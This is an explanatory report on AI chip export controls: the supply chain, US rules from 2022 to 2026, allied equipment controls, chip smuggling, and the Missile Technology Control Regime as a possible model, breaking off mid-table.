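# Should a Global Treaty Govern AI Chip Exports? The Missile Technology Control Regime and Other Models

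## What are AI chips, and who controls their export now?

An AI chip is a high-performance processor that data centres use to train and run large AI models. Nvidia's H100 and H200 are the best-known examples. These chips are designed to multiply large tables of numbers very fast, and developers wire thousands of them together to train a single model. They measure the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation.

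Only a few companies in a few countries can make advanced AI chips. The United States governs most of the trade through its own export rules, which other supplier countries partly follow. Since 2022, it has used those rules mainly to keep advanced chips from China. An international agreement could govern the trade instead. Possible models range from voluntary arrangements, such as the Missile Technology Control Regime of 1987, to treaties with inspectors. How much an agreement would add depends on its purpose and on what the American rules already cover.

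### From design to finished chip

Nvidia and AMD, both in California, design most of the AI chips on sale and own no factories. Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centres. All four companies rely on specialised design software, most of it from two American firms, Synopsys and Cadence. The design then goes to a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' plans. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes nearly all of the leading AI chips. Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States run the only other foundries close to its level. China's SMIC, which makes chips for Huawei, uses older equipment.

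In the foundry, lithography machines project the pattern of the circuit onto a coated disc of silicon. Other machines etch the pattern and lay down new material, and the cycle repeats for dozens of layers. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells machines that use it. ASML depends on mirrors from Zeiss in Germany and light sources from its own plant in San Diego. Foundries buy etching, deposition and inspection machines from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan.

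A fast processor is of little use if data reach it slowly, so AI chips carry high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. The H200 shows how much this memory matters, since it is essentially an H100 processor with more and faster memory. Packaging, the last step, joins processor and memory on a common base. TSMC does most of this work for AI chips, and contractors such as ASE in Taiwan and Amkor in the United States do some of the rest.

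The chain therefore depends on the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, but to different degrees. A buyer refused memory by one firm can try two others, but a foundry refused by ASML has no other supplier. Withholding finished chips denies a country computing power now, while withholding chipmaking equipment denies it the means to produce its own chips later. An agreement on AI chips would have to settle whether it covers the chips, the equipment or both.

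### How an export control works

An export control is a national rule that forbids sending listed goods, software or know-how abroad without a government licence. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and applies the rules for AI chips. Its control list describes items by technical performance rather than brand, so the rules can cover a new product from the day it goes on sale.

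The main measure of AI chips is total processing performance, or TPP. It is the number of operations, in trillions, that a chip can perform per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved. Nvidia rates the H200 at about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of about 15,800. With 8-bit numbers, the speed doubles but the bit length halves, so a manufacturer cannot change the TPP by quoting the higher speed.

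An exporter whose product exceeds the threshold may need a licence because of the destination, the buyer (for example, a company that is blacklisted or headquartered in a listed country) or the intended use. Officials decide under a review policy that BIS announces in advance. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless there is a special reason to approve, while under case-by-case review they weigh each application on its facts. After delivery, they can visit to check that the goods are where the buyer promised and are being used as the buyer said. These end-use checks need the host government's cooperation. When BIS introduced its first AI chip controls, it made clear that it might tighten restrictions on companies whose governments block the checks, according to *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China*, by the trade lawyers at Sandler,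 Travis & Rosenberg.

A rule that covered only goods leaving American ports would miss most AI chips, because TSMC makes them in Taiwan. Under the *de minimis* test, American law also controls a foreign product if controlled American content exceeds a set share of its value, usually 25 per cent. The foreign direct product rule goes much further, covering goods made abroad with American technology or software, or on machines derived from them, even if the goods contain no American parts and never enter the United States. Every advanced foundry uses American machines, so this rule works almost like a global one. A chip shipped from Taiwan to China needs permission from BIS, and a foundry that shipped without it could lose the machines, spare parts and software it runs on.

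### Acting alone, in a group or by treaty

Controls are unilateral when one state imposes them, plurilateral when a few states do so together, and multilateral when a standing group applies common rules. The American chip rules are unilateral, although the Netherlands and Japan have adopted their own controls on chipmaking equipment.

Export control agreements also differ in how firmly they bind their participants. In a voluntary regime, governments agree politically to align their national controls, and a member that licenses a sale against the group's wishes breaks no international law. The Missile Technology Control Regime is a voluntary regime of states that make the controlled goods, a type often called a supplier club. A binding treaty, such as the Chemical Weapons Convention, creates legal duties for the states that ratify it. The Convention also has its own inspectors.

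National export controls would remain under either form. Customs officers would still enforce domestic law, and national officials would still review licence applications. But under a treaty, a government could no longer change its rules by itself, as the United States has often done since 2022.

### The American rules from 2022 to 2026

On 7 October 2022 BIS imposed export controls on advanced AI chips and the computers that contain them, as it recalled in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). The same package covered chipmaking equipment and supercomputers, and its main targets were China and Macau. According to a legal briefing, Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023), it also added new foreign direct product rules and restricted what Americans may do in this field anywhere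 in the world, even where no American goods are involved. A chip needed a licence only if it scored at least 4,800 on the scale above and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia slowed its chips' connections, left their AI performance largely unchanged, and sold them to China as the A800 and H800.

BIS closed that gap a year later. Its October 2023 rules, which Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) describes, replaced the connection speed criterion with performance density. This is the processing score divided by the area of the chip, and it catches small, efficient chips that a buyer could combine into a large system. BIS had also seen Chinese companies obtain restricted items through third countries, so it extended licence requirements to 43 countries, including Vietnam, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Once the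 rules took effect on 17 November 2023, supplying the chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China required a licence, wherever the company received them. In December 2024, BIS extended its reach over foreign-made goods again through *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) and brought high-bandwidth memory under control.

Up to this point the rules concerned China and places through which chips might reach it. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025 in its last days, would have required a licence for the whole world and divided countries into three tiers, with the following terms in Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025):

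| Tier | Countries | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Allies | 18, including Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Taiwan and the United Kingdom | Unlimited chips |
| Middle tier | All others, including India, Israel, Poland and Switzerland | By default 790 million TPP per country (about 50,000 H200s); up to double for governments that gave security commitments |
| Countries under a US arms embargo, and Macau | China, Russia and about twenty others | Presumption of denial, also for their companies abroad |

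The rule made exceptions for small orders and trusted operators. Any one recipient could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, roughly 1,700 H200s, without a licence. A large cloud company could obtain a single authorisation to build data centres in most of the world if it kept at least 75 per cent of its controlled chips in the United States and certain allied countries, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). No government has come closer to allocating AI computing power worldwide, but the United States acted alone, and industry and several American partners protested.

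In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the AI Diffusion Rule and not enforce it in the meantime. The older controls on China stayed, and Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes two warnings issued with the announcement. The first was that anyone who used Huawei's Ascend chips risked breaking American rules. The second was that exporters should treat it as a red flag if a data centre trained models for Chinese companies, because the work might serve weapons programmes or military intelligence. A red flag obliges an exporter to ask more questions but does not ban the export.

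For China itself the policy then loosened. President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that the United States would allow sales of the H200, and BIS put this into law in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), effective on 15 January. Chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second moved from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. That covers the H200 and AMD's MI325X. The conditions are heavy:

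- The exporter must show that American customers will not wait longer for their orders and that the Chinese order will not take foundry capacity from them.
- Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers have received for use at home.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from every shipment.
- The buyer must screen its own customers and keep unauthorised parties from using the chips over a network.

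The easier policy applies only to exports from the United States. Chips shipped to China directly from a factory abroad, and chips sold to Chinese companies outside China, still face a presumption of denial. A chip made in Taiwan must therefore enter the United States before it can go to China under the new terms. On 14 January Trump imposed a 25 per cent tariff on such chips when they are imported for customers outside the United States. According to Mondaq (2026), the tariff is how he is carrying out his earlier promise that the US government would receive a quarter of the sales. BIS expected about 100 more licence applications a year, though Chinese firms may not want the H200 on these terms.

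Officials were also working on a replacement for the Diffusion Rule. In March 2026 Reuters obtained a draft that would again have applied worldwide, this time without a general exemption for allies. According to *US mulls new rules for AI chip exports*, the Reuters report as carried by the Indian Express, the requirements increased with the number of chips. Even an installation of fewer than 1,000 chips could need a licence, unless the exporter monitored them and the recipient ran software that prevented them from being linked into a cluster. Firms that wanted up to 100,000 chips would need their government to give assurances to the US government. Installations of up to 200,000 could require visits by US officials. For 200,000 or more, the foreign country might have to invest in American data centres or give security guarantees. Saif Khan, who had worked on national security in the Biden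 administration, thought the rule could help prevent diversion to China but was too broad, and saw a risk that it would be used to pressure allies in negotiations.

The Commerce Department withdrew its draft rule on global AI chip permits on 13 March, about two weeks after sending it to other agencies. A former official attributed the withdrawal to differing views inside the administration, according to CNA's *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) confirmed the withdrawal. Because the Diffusion Rule was unenforced but had not been repealed, companies were unsure which older provisions still applied. On 31 May 2026, BIS clarified that one of them, the 2023 licence requirement, still covered the subsidiaries of Chinese companies in third countries, as Crowell &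 Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reported.

That left remote access, the use of chips in another country's data centre over a network. A Chinese company could not lawfully buy the best chips, but it appeared that it could rent time on them in Malaysia or Singapore. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) connects this opening with the sudden rise of Southeast Asian countries among the largest importers of AI chips. BIS moved against it in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule, which means that it took effect at once, on 19 November 2026, while the public could still comment. (The text speaks of "Super Intelligence" where earlier rules had "artificial intelligence", because an executive order changed the official term.)

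Under the new rule, an exporter needs a licence to send AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. That is about 760 chips by the H200's score. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Diffusion Rule let through orders more than twice that size as small orders. An operator cannot stay below the threshold by dividing the work among connected sites. If a data centre will not say who its customers are, BIS presumes the exporter knew that the centre exceeded the threshold. A data centre operator that takes on Chinese customers after the chips arrive also needs its own licence, and one that already served them had 90 days to obtain one. BIS reviews these applications case by case. It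 exempts systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops.

The rule also requires a licence for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever their use, because BIS sees a high risk of diversion there. American companies in those five countries are exempt if their suppliers report the shipments. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved parties, though the Emirates had already come under licence requirements in 2023. Governments that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or a lower standing in the American control system. Foundries also have less freedom to accept orders from chip designers that BIS has not approved, and Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for designers in Israel.

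In the same rule, BIS formally withdrew the Diffusion Rule but kept the part that applies the foreign direct product rule for AI chips worldwide. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls this a major development. The licence requirement for every country is gone, but BIS still has the legal basis to reimpose it.

It is uncertain whether the remote-access part would stand up in court. BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. It had also supported a bill to give it authority over such services, but Congress has not passed it. BIS now also maintains that its 2023 rule always covered data centres that work mainly for Chinese companies, and it invites firms that read the rule otherwise to report themselves. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National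 Security Council had directed and written the text, an unusual arrangement. Comments are open until 19 January 2027, so the details may still change.

Within eleven months, one American administration allowed H200 sales to China, drafted and then dropped a worldwide permit system, and restricted the renting of chips in third countries. Another supplier government that had aligned its law with the American position in January would have had to revise it by November. Common rules would change less often, but American officials would have to give up some of their freedom to make such changes.

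### Two aims that need different members

An agreement on AI chips could aim to deny them to a rival, which has been the declared purpose of the American rules from the start. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) refers to restricting China's ability to obtain technology for modernising its military, and the January 2026 rule, which relaxed the controls, still cites the need to maintain American technological superiority. Such an agreement needs as members the states that could supply the chips or the equipment, because a single supplier outside the group can sell the rival what the others refuse to. The rival is left out because its consent is unnecessary and, as a member, it would learn what the others know about its purchases. The members do not have to limit their own use of AI, since the point is to stay ahead.

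The other aim is to limit dangerous AI everywhere, whoever builds it. The concern is what a model can do, such as help someone make a biological weapon or attack a power grid. A supplier club is too small for this purpose. The United States and China have the leading AI developers, so an agreement that left out either country would leave much of the risk unaddressed. Countries that host large data centres would also have to join, even if they make no chips. An export rule would not be enough, because a chip that an American company installs in Texas, or a Huawei chip in Shenzhen, never crosses a border. Members would have to accept limits at home and let others check that they comply.

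The November rule mixes the two. In its preamble, BIS lists weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks and disinformation among the things that advanced models could support. Yet whether a company needs a licence depends almost entirely on where it has its headquarters. An American firm in Singapore can receive the chips without a licence and use them to train the same kind of model that BIS does not want China to have.

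Better records of where chips go and action against diversion would serve both aims, so governments with different motives could support the same first steps. But the aims conflict over China. A denial agreement is meant to keep chips from China, while an agreement to limit dangerous AI needs China to sign it. China would have little reason to admit inspectors to its data centres if the other parties still refused to sell it the chips.

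## What can one country's export controls not do alone?

A government can forbid its own companies to sell chips or chipmaking equipment to a rival, but a foreign firm may then make the sale instead, which is known as backfilling. The government can also restrict what foreign buyers do with the goods. But once the goods are abroad, it needs local help to find out whether they have been passed on to a prohibited buyer, which is known as diversion. An agreement among suppliers can stop backfilling, but diversion calls for help from a different group, the countries the goods pass through.

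### Why each supplier sells

The United States imposed its October 2022 export controls without a foreign partner. A few months later, War on the Rocks' *How to Win Friends and Choke China's Chip Supply* warned that other countries' firms would have good commercial reasons to replace American technology in China. A simple game with illustrative figures shows why suppliers may do so even if they would all prefer that nobody sold.

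Two countries, A and B, can supply the same equipment to a buyer that both regard as a threat. The buyer's orders are worth 10, split equally if both sell. If one or both sell, each country loses 8 in security. Each cell gives A's result first, then B's.

| | B refuses | B sells |
|---|---|---|
| **A refuses** | 0, 0 | −8, 2 |
| **A sells** | 2, −8 | −3, −3 |

If B refuses, A can refuse too and get 0, or take the whole order and get 10 − 8 = 2. If B sells, the harm is done either way, and A gets −8 by refusing but 5 − 8 = −3 by selling. In both cases, A does better by selling. The same is true of B, so both sell and get −3, when they could both have refused and got 0. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. With these rules, it arises whenever the security harm is less than the value of the whole order but more than half of it.

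Under a no-undercut rule, such as the one in the missile regime, members promise not to sell what another member has refused to sell, at least without consulting that member first. Suppose A refuses the order and tells B. If B keeps the promise, both get 0, and A no longer risks −8. If A sells, B may sell too, and both get −3, so A refuses.

B could still gain 2 by breaking its promise, but the prospect of future orders may be enough to deter it. Suppose a similar order comes every year and one breach ends the arrangement for good. If B breaks its promise, it gains 2 once and loses 3 in every later year. If B values each year's result at a fraction *w* of the year before, the later losses add up to 3*w*/(1 − *w*), which is at least 2 once *w* reaches 0.4. B therefore keeps its promise unless it cares very little about the future. But A must be able to detect a breach, so members have to share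 information about what they refuse and sell.

If A is the only supplier, no other country can backfill when it refuses to sell. On these figures A would still sell, because it gains 2, even though B, which sells nothing, loses 8. But B has only one government to persuade, and if it offers A anything between 2 and 8 to refuse, both will be better off. If A put its own security cost at 12, it would refuse without being asked.

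Both situations occur in the chip trade. Only ASML makes extreme ultraviolet machines, and the Dutch government, under American pressure, has never let it ship them to Chinese customers, according to a Reuters report, XM's *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US*. The United States is close to being the only supplier of finished AI chips, because its companies design most of them and its foreign direct product rule covers the foundries. But American and Japanese firms compete to sell etching and deposition machines, so if one country refuses a sale, the order can move to the other. The game exaggerates in one respect, because real harm grows with the quantity and quality of what the buyer gets. A lone refusal can still slow the buyer if the other supplier's machines are worse or arrive later.

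The US House Select Committee on China found signs of backfilling. While Washington tightened the rules for American firms, ASML and Tokyo Electron substantially increased their sales to Chinese companies under US restrictions, according to The Standard's *US report says European giant others sell to Chinese military linked companies*. ARY News' *US lawmakers call for broader ban on chipmaking tool sales to China* reports that Chinese chipmakers lawfully bought $38 billion of equipment from the five largest toolmakers in 2024, 66 per cent more than in 2022.

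Only part of that can count as backfilling, because American firms also sold a great deal to China. China accounted for 36 per cent of revenue at both ASML and Applied Materials in 2024 and as much as 44 per cent at Tokyo Electron, according to Caixin Global's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025). The committee's *Selling the Forges of the Future* found that BIS had licensed sales to SMIC after blacklisting it in 2020.

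### The Dutch and Japanese controls on equipment

The Biden administration reached an understanding with the Netherlands and Japan in January 2023. Robert Rogowsky, a professor of trade and diplomacy, describes it in *Strategic Export Controls and the G7 Coordination Challenge* (2026) as informal and says the three governments chose not to publish its terms. Each government then wrote its own rules at its own pace.

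Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023. Together, the American, Japanese and Dutch rules restricted equipment for making denser memory chips and processors of the 14- to 16-nanometre generation and below (lower numbers mean denser circuits), according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML warns that more U.S. sanctions against China could have a major impact on its business*.

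The Dutch rules mattered most for lithography. They concerned deep ultraviolet machines, the generation before extreme ultraviolet. The better ones, called immersion machines, print finer detail by holding a film of water between the lens and the silicon. The government announced the controls to parliament on 8 March 2023, published them on 30 June and put them into force on 1 September. *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (Government of the Netherlands, 2023) called the step "country-neutral" and justified it by the military uses of advanced chips.

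From September 2023, ASML needed a Dutch licence to export its NXT:2000i and later immersion machines. Some deliveries continued under a 2023 licence, which the government partly revoked around the end of the year, according to ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024). The Dutch rules did not cover two older immersion machines, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i.

In October 2023 the United States acted alone to restrict exports of two ASML chipmaking machines, on the ground that they contained some American parts. The restriction applied only to certain advanced factories, and ASML's finance chief expected it to affect "a handful of fabs" in China, according to Export Compliance Daily's *ASML Not Expecting Licenses for Several Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2024). Members of the Dutch parliament asked what was left of Dutch sovereignty, and ASML struggled to follow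 two licensing systems.

On 7 September 2024, the Netherlands began requiring its own export licence for both machines. ASML then had to apply to the Dutch government instead of the American one, as ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024) explains. *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024) says the Dutch government decides case by case and stresses that it has not imposed a ban. In April 2025, the government added certain measuring and inspection equipment to its controls, as *Klever* (2025) had announced.

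About twenty months passed between the understanding and the Dutch rules for the older machines. Just Security's *It Takes More Than Two to Tango*, which argues for a new group of equipment suppliers, blames this delay for a rush of Chinese orders and says the machines could be exported without a license until September 2024. That overstates the gap, because the American restriction had covered the most advanced factories for almost a year by then, though other Chinese buyers could still order the machines freely.

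The rush shows in ASML's accounts. China's share of its sales rose from 8 per cent in the first quarter of 2023 to 24 per cent in the second, according to Asia Financial, and to 46 per cent in the third, according to Caixin Global's *ASML Sees China Sales Normalizing in 2026 After Backlog Fueled Surge* (2025). In the Centre for European Reform's *China's soaring Dutch imports signal stockpiling of ASML kit*, the economist Sander Tordoir points to the purchases in national trade statistics. Some of the sales came from a backlog of earlier orders rather than stockpiling. The buying continued, and by the House committee's count China bought more than half of ASML's immersion machines in 2024.

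Chinese chipmakers can use these machines to print finer circuits than a single exposure allows. In multi-patterning, a factory splits a dense pattern into two or more coarser ones and prints them in turn, fitting the lines of one between the lines of another. Every extra pass takes machine time and can introduce errors, so the chips cost more and fewer of them work. SMIC has used older immersion machines to make 7-nanometre chips, according to Wccftech's *ASML Will Now Require Dutch License To Ship Older Chip Machines*, and Asia Financial reports attempts at 5 nanometres, the generation of Nvidia's H100. SMIC had already made a 7-nanometre chip by 2022, before the rush. The stockpile added the capacity to make such chips in larger numbers.

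A common start date for all three governments' controls would have shortened the rush, but not by much if they had announced it as far ahead as the Dutch did in March 2023. That announcement gave buyers almost six months to place orders.

### Smuggled chips

Diversion became a serious problem later than backfilling. Gregory Allen, an export control specialist, told a House committee that there was no public evidence of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips before October 2023. According to his industry sources, such smuggling was under way by early 2024.

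The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimates that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Nobody can count such shipments, so its 2025 paper, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, models two routes: shell companies that buy small lots from resellers, and front companies that pose as cloud providers and buy in bulk. The paper assigns a range of plausible values to each unknown, such as the number of front companies or the size of an order, and repeats the calculation many times with random draws from those ranges. At the median, smuggled chips would make up about a tenth of the training capacity that China acquired that year, but the share could range from 1 to 40 per cent.

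For the whole period to the end of 2025, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) arrives at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. (One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, so a newer chip counts as more than one.) That would be about a third of China's AI computing power. Epoch, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated the flow from both ends:

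- **Leaving lawful channels.** Public allegations add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch discounted them for false or exaggerated claims and then scaled them up, assuming that only about a quarter of diversion comes to light. This gave about 530,000.
- **On sale in China.** Epoch multiplied the estimated number of sellers by the number of chips each handles, then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. This gave about 700,000.

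The two results are close, and the 2024 chip count is close to the CNAS figure, but this is weaker confirmation than it looks. Epoch took much of its model of the Chinese market from CNAS. It based the detection rate partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, because nobody knows the rate for chips. Two cases account for about nine-tenths of the computing power in its list of alleged diversions, and one of them rested on press reports alone. Still, even the bottom of the range exceeds the roughly 220,000 H100-equivalents that China lawfully imported as Nvidia H20s, which were designed to comply with the American rules, before BIS restricted them in April 2025. The estimate also leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

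Prosecutors have documented a smaller part of the trade. In October 2025 a Houston company and its owner pleaded guilty to smuggling after exporting or trying to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. The largest case followed in March 2026. A company in Southeast Asia had bought about $2.5 billion of servers, and prosecutors allege that at least $510 million of them went to China within a few weeks in 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. The Indian Express's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that one of the three defendants has since pleaded guilty.

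In October 2026 federal agents arrested a Californian over another $300 million of servers, allegedly sent through Malaysia and Singapore, according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*. By December EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) counted 14 defendants in five American cases. Taiwanese prosecutors had indicted nine more people and alleged that 74 of 130 servers had entered China. Most of this is unproven, apart from the guilty pleas. The alleged methods are familiar from other smuggling: false paperwork, intermediaries, relabelled goods and, in the largest case, decoys for inspectors.

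These cases show how much the United States depends on other governments. Exports to Malaysia and Singapore did not need a licence at the time, so a shipment could look lawful when it left, and after that the evidence was abroad. Singapore's authorities arrested three people over servers worth $390 million, and Taiwan's prosecutors brought charges under their own law. BIS is also short of money. CNAS estimates that smugglers made about $140 million from just three reported cases, more than double the bureau's annual enforcement budget of $55 million. Congress can raise the budget, and chips that report their location might help, but American officials would still need permission to search a warehouse in Malaysia. An agreement limited to the countries that make the chips would not give them that permission.

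### The case for acting alone

Where the United States is almost the only supplier, partners have little to withhold, and an agreement would mainly give them a say in American decisions, which would slow those decisions down. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed its remote-access rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later, with parts that industry had not expected, according to Morrison Foerster. The Dutch government took almost six months to bring its first controls into force.

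Surprise matters because buyers stockpile when they have warning of new controls. The more ministries and companies a government consults, the harder it is to keep a plan secret. BIS does not always keep its plans secret even when it acts alone, and Rogowsky lists its habit of signalling new rules in advance among the weaknesses of American policy. A government may also have intelligence about a buyer that it would share with one close ally but not with a large group.

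Control lists also need frequent revision. BIS rewrote its chip criteria within a year of Nvidia's first workaround, whereas a single member's objection can stall a group that decides by consensus. A government acting alone can relax controls just as fast. Rogowsky recounts that in 2025 BIS required licences for sales of chip design software to China, then dropped the requirement in July in return for China's agreement to resume licensing rare earth magnets for American firms. A common list would have made that deal much harder.

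Bilateral deals also let Washington ask each buyer for something different. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates agreed to invest in the United States as part of their deals for American chips. In March 2026 the Commerce Department called those deals its model for wider rules, according to a Reuters report on the department's draft rules, published in The Business Times. Taiwan must write the foreign direct product rule into its own export regulations under a trade agreement that offers it better access to the American market, according to Just Security. BIS will consider how effective export controls are in the five countries that came under licence requirements in November 2026, and how well those countries work with its investigators, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*. Washington would lose most of this leverage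 under a treaty that promised chips to every member on equal terms.

Not all of it improves security, however. An investment in an American data centre does not stop chips from being diverted from a foreign one. The rare earth exchange has a similar drawback, because an ally that has given up sales for security may wonder why the United States traded away one of its own controls.

Pressure on allies also causes resentment. The MATCH Act, a bill that a House committee advanced in April 2026, would extend American jurisdiction over an ally's equipment if the ally did not align its rules with America's within 240 days. The Dutch cabinet objects that this would infringe the country's sovereignty. In the same month, China issued regulations that let it forbid foreign companies operating in China from complying with such laws, so ASML could have to break either American or Chinese law.

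In the two-supplier game, such a threat makes selling alone less attractive to the ally. It works only while the ally needs what the United States would withhold, and each use gives the ally another reason to look for substitutes. An equipment maker can replace American parts, and a country that resents the terms for American chips can look for another supplier. War on the Rocks expected American chokepoints to weaken over time for similar reasons, and recommended exempting countries with similar controls from the extraterritorial rules. The United States made such an exemption for the two older ASML machines in September 2024. American pressure had helped bring about the Dutch controls, but the two governments' dispute over who should license the machines ended only when Washington left licensing to The Hague.

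## How does the Missile Technology Control Regime work, and did it work?

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is a voluntary arrangement in which 35 states align their export controls on missiles, large drones, and the equipment and know-how for making them. Seven industrial countries founded it in 1987 to keep new nuclear powers from acquiring missiles to deliver their bombs. If one of the seven refused to sell something, another might sell it instead, a problem that suppliers of chipmaking equipment also face today.

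### From a presidential directive to a quiet arrangement

In the 1950s and 1960s, the United States helped India, Brazil, Pakistan and other countries with rockets for research and space flight. But a rocket that can put a satellite into orbit can also carry a warhead, and by 1980 several governments were visibly acquiring that ability. South Korea, Taiwan and Libya had tested missiles, Iraq had tried to buy rocket stages from Italy, and India had launched a satellite on its own rocket. Tom Karako, a missile specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, recounts this history in *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, which argues that the regime has outlived many of its assumptions.

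American officials had already considered something closer to a global rule. During talks with the Soviet Union in 1978 and 1979 on limiting arms sales, they suggested putting ballistic missiles at the top of a list of "weapons of ill repute", but the two sides reached no agreement. President Reagan turned to export controls instead. His directive of 30 November 1982, NSDD-70, made it American policy to hinder the spread of foreign missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons.

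Karako dates the first talks with the other members of the G7 group of leading industrial countries to the same year. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's overview, *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)*, formal discussions began in 1983 among the United States, France, West Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom, and Canada and Japan joined later. The seven reached an interim agreement in 1985 and announced the regime on 16 April 1987.

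The founders had several reasons to prefer a quiet arrangement to a treaty. They wanted to obstruct particular missile programmes, and could do that by coordinating their existing laws. A treaty like the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would have sought worldwide membership, including the countries whose programmes they wanted to obstruct. Karako adds that some founders were only half committed, because their companies stood to lose sales. The arrangement also let existing cooperation continue, such as the American supply of Polaris and Trident missiles to Britain.

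### Why 500 kilograms and 300 kilometres?

The regime is strictest about rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms over at least 300 kilometres. Both numbers come from a working group that met at the US Defense Department on 3 June 1983. Richard Speier, a Pentagon official who helped negotiate the regime, later described how the group chose them, and Karako reprints his account.

The weight came from a staff member at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. This person estimated that the lightest nuclear payload a new nuclear power was likely to develop in the medium term would weigh between 450 and 1,000 kilograms. The group based the distance on the Korean peninsula, the most compact region to which it expected nuclear-capable missiles to spread. An army there would need a range of about 300 kilometres to keep its launchers well behind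 the front and still hit targets well beyond it.

The group also considered exempting missiles with less than an even chance of landing within 10 kilometres of the target, because even a nuclear weapon that missed by that much would do much less damage to a spread-out city, but the final threshold has no accuracy test. In practice, it applied mainly to the Soviet Scud, which Karako calls the only complete ballistic missile above the threshold that had spread widely by 1987.

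A missile flies further with a lighter warhead, so a seller could try to stay below the threshold by advertising a heavy warhead and a short range. China's M-11, the subject of a long dispute with the United States, is an example. *Dong Feng-11 (CSS-7)* (Meisel, 2017) lists its range as 280 to 300 kilometres with an 800-kilogram warhead. At 280 kilometres it would fall just short of the threshold, but the buyer might fit a 500-kilogram warhead instead, and the missile would then fly further.

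A rough calculation of the new range uses the launch weight of 3,800 kilograms in CSIS's *DF-11* and an assumed exhaust speed of 2,300 metres per second. It leaves out air resistance and gravity while the engine burns.

1. A missile that leaves at the best angle, 45 degrees, travels a distance of *v*²/*g*, where *v* is its speed when the fuel runs out and *g* is the acceleration of gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. To fly 280 kilometres it needs a speed of about 1,660 metres per second.
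2. That speed equals the exhaust speed multiplied by the natural logarithm of the launch weight divided by the weight without fuel. The missile must therefore weigh about 1,850 kilograms without fuel, which means that it burns about 1,950 kilograms.
3. With the lighter warhead, the missile weighs 3,500 kilograms at launch and 1,550 kilograms without fuel. Its speed rises to about 1,870 metres per second and its range to about 360 kilometres.

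The engine and fuel are the same as before, but the missile is now well over the threshold. For this reason, the regime's control list, the *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024), refers to what a system is "capable of" delivering and tells governments to consider whether its user could trade payload for range. It defines range as the greatest distance the design allows with full tanks, whatever limits the operator sets. For a drone, it counts a one-way flight, even if the owner expects it to return.

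### What the members promise

The regime is based on two documents. The Guidelines, a few pages long, set out a common export policy, and the 82-page Annex lists the controlled items. These items fall into two categories, and a separate rule covers the plants that make the more sensitive ones.

| Items | Examples | Rule |
|---|---|---|
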